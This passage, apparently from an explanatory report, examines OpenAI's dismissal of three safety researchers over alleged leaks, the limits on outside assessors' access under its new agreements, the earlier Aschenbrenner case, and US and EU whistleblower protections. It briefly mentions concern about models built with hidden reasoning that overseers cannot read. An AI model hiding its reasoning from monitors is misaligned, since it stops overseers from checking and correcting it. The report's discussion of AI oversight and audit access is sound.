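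Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly reading an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting work. She says she asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake in September, and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI has not publicly said what information it believes the three mishandled, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. The researchers say they never got a written explanation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Some of the deleted messages might have settled the matter, but even an innocent researcher can no longer produce them.

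The public evidence is consistent with a serious leak, a minor breach of procedure or a pretext. OpenAI's silence doesn't favor any of these explanations, because an employer that fears a lawsuit would keep quiet in all three cases. Many commentators side with the researchers because of how OpenAI has treated earlier critics. That history is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence about what these three people did.

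### What happened to the outside assessors

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging a culture that puts rapid development ahead of safety.

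The agreements are narrower than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can't read the company's Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

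Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without prior approval, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The rule makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents employees from telling an assessor about a problem without OpenAI knowing. Wang worries in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

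Anthropic also restricts what its assessors can see. It gives METR staff access much like an employee's and tells its own employees to share information with them, but it withholds model architectures because of the risk of leaks. Withholding them could hide the kind of design change that Balesni and Korbak were worried about.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared his memo on poor security with the board after a major security incident, and that HR had given him an official warning for it. He says HR called his worry about Chinese spying racist and unconstructive.

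Aschenbrenner says OpenAI then told him it was dismissing him for sharing a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers. He says he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often asked outsiders for comments on such documents. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

In both years, staff who had criticized OpenAI sent safety-related material to outside researchers, and the company treated their contacts as a breach of confidence. But Aschenbrenner could name the document he was dismissed for, so outsiders could at least discuss whether it was harmless. The three researchers dismissed in 2026 say they can't do the same.

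In these two disputes, Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to protect its secrets better, and Korbak wanted it to show auditors more. A company that punishes both kinds of critic may learn less about its weak security and its unsafe models.

### When a warning looks like a leak

A security team investigating a leak has to judge employees partly by their visible behaviour. In the OpenAI case, the team could see that some staff knew about a secret design, had talked to an outsider about related subjects, used an unapproved app and had set messages to disappear. A spy might do all of that, but Korbak regarded the same behaviour as part of his job with METR. He calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation if someone steals the phone.

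A document can still reveal a secret after the secret has been edited out. If an OpenAI researcher urgently asks other companies not to build models with hidden reasoning, a rival may guess that OpenAI is building one. The security team may be right that the request gives a competitor a hint about the next model, even if the researcher is also right that it warns of a danger no company can deal with alone.

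Greenblatt's several roles made it harder to distinguish permitted disclosures from leaks. He was promoting an agreement between companies, working on METR's authorized investigation and, by Balesni's account, suspected of leaking. OpenAI might have allowed someone to message him about the Hugging Face logs but not about Astra's design.

Intent also matters less to a security team than to a critic, because a rival can use a disclosed method just as well if the person who disclosed it wanted to prevent a catastrophe. But a company that considers only what information was disclosed will treat honest critics like thieves. Accepting any good motive as a defense, though, will give spies an excuse.

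Written rules would remove some of this uncertainty. A company could specify which outsiders each employee may contact, which subjects they may discuss and which channel they must use, and it could keep the messages. An honest employee could then use those records to prove that she followed the rules. She would also need a way to reach the board or a regulator directly, because the records would not help her report the managers who control them.

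### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this leaves a gap for AI, because a dangerous model may be legal. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because a law required it to.

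California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their employer is violating the act or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

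The act doesn't list journalists or private auditors among the people who can receive protected reports. It therefore wouldn't clearly protect a researcher who told METR about a worrying design, though it might protect her if she reported it to a manager. It's also uncertain whether a court would consider the loss of a readable chain of thought a specific and substantial danger.

New York's general labour law, which predates its RAISE Act, protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. In the EU, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act took effect in August 2026, but neither law is much help to most researchers in San Francisco.

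Federal trade-secret law gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. That could protect a researcher who reported that a company lied in its published safety framework. It would not protect a researcher who posted the secret online, or one who reported a danger that broke no law.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report either a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger or lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology. A future employee with Aschenbrenner's complaint might therefore qualify. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through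 the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a separate package before the House of Representatives would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. One of its sponsors hoped for a floor vote in December. If Congress removed SB 53's protections without passing Grassley's bill or a similar one, staff in California would again depend mainly on laws that protect people who report illegal conduct.

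Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower protection among the security measures of ISL2. It belongs there because an employee who can safely report a problem has less reason to send documents to a stranger. People posing as journalists, as Sella Nevo described, will find it harder to recruit an employee who has already reported her concerns to a regulator and kept her job.
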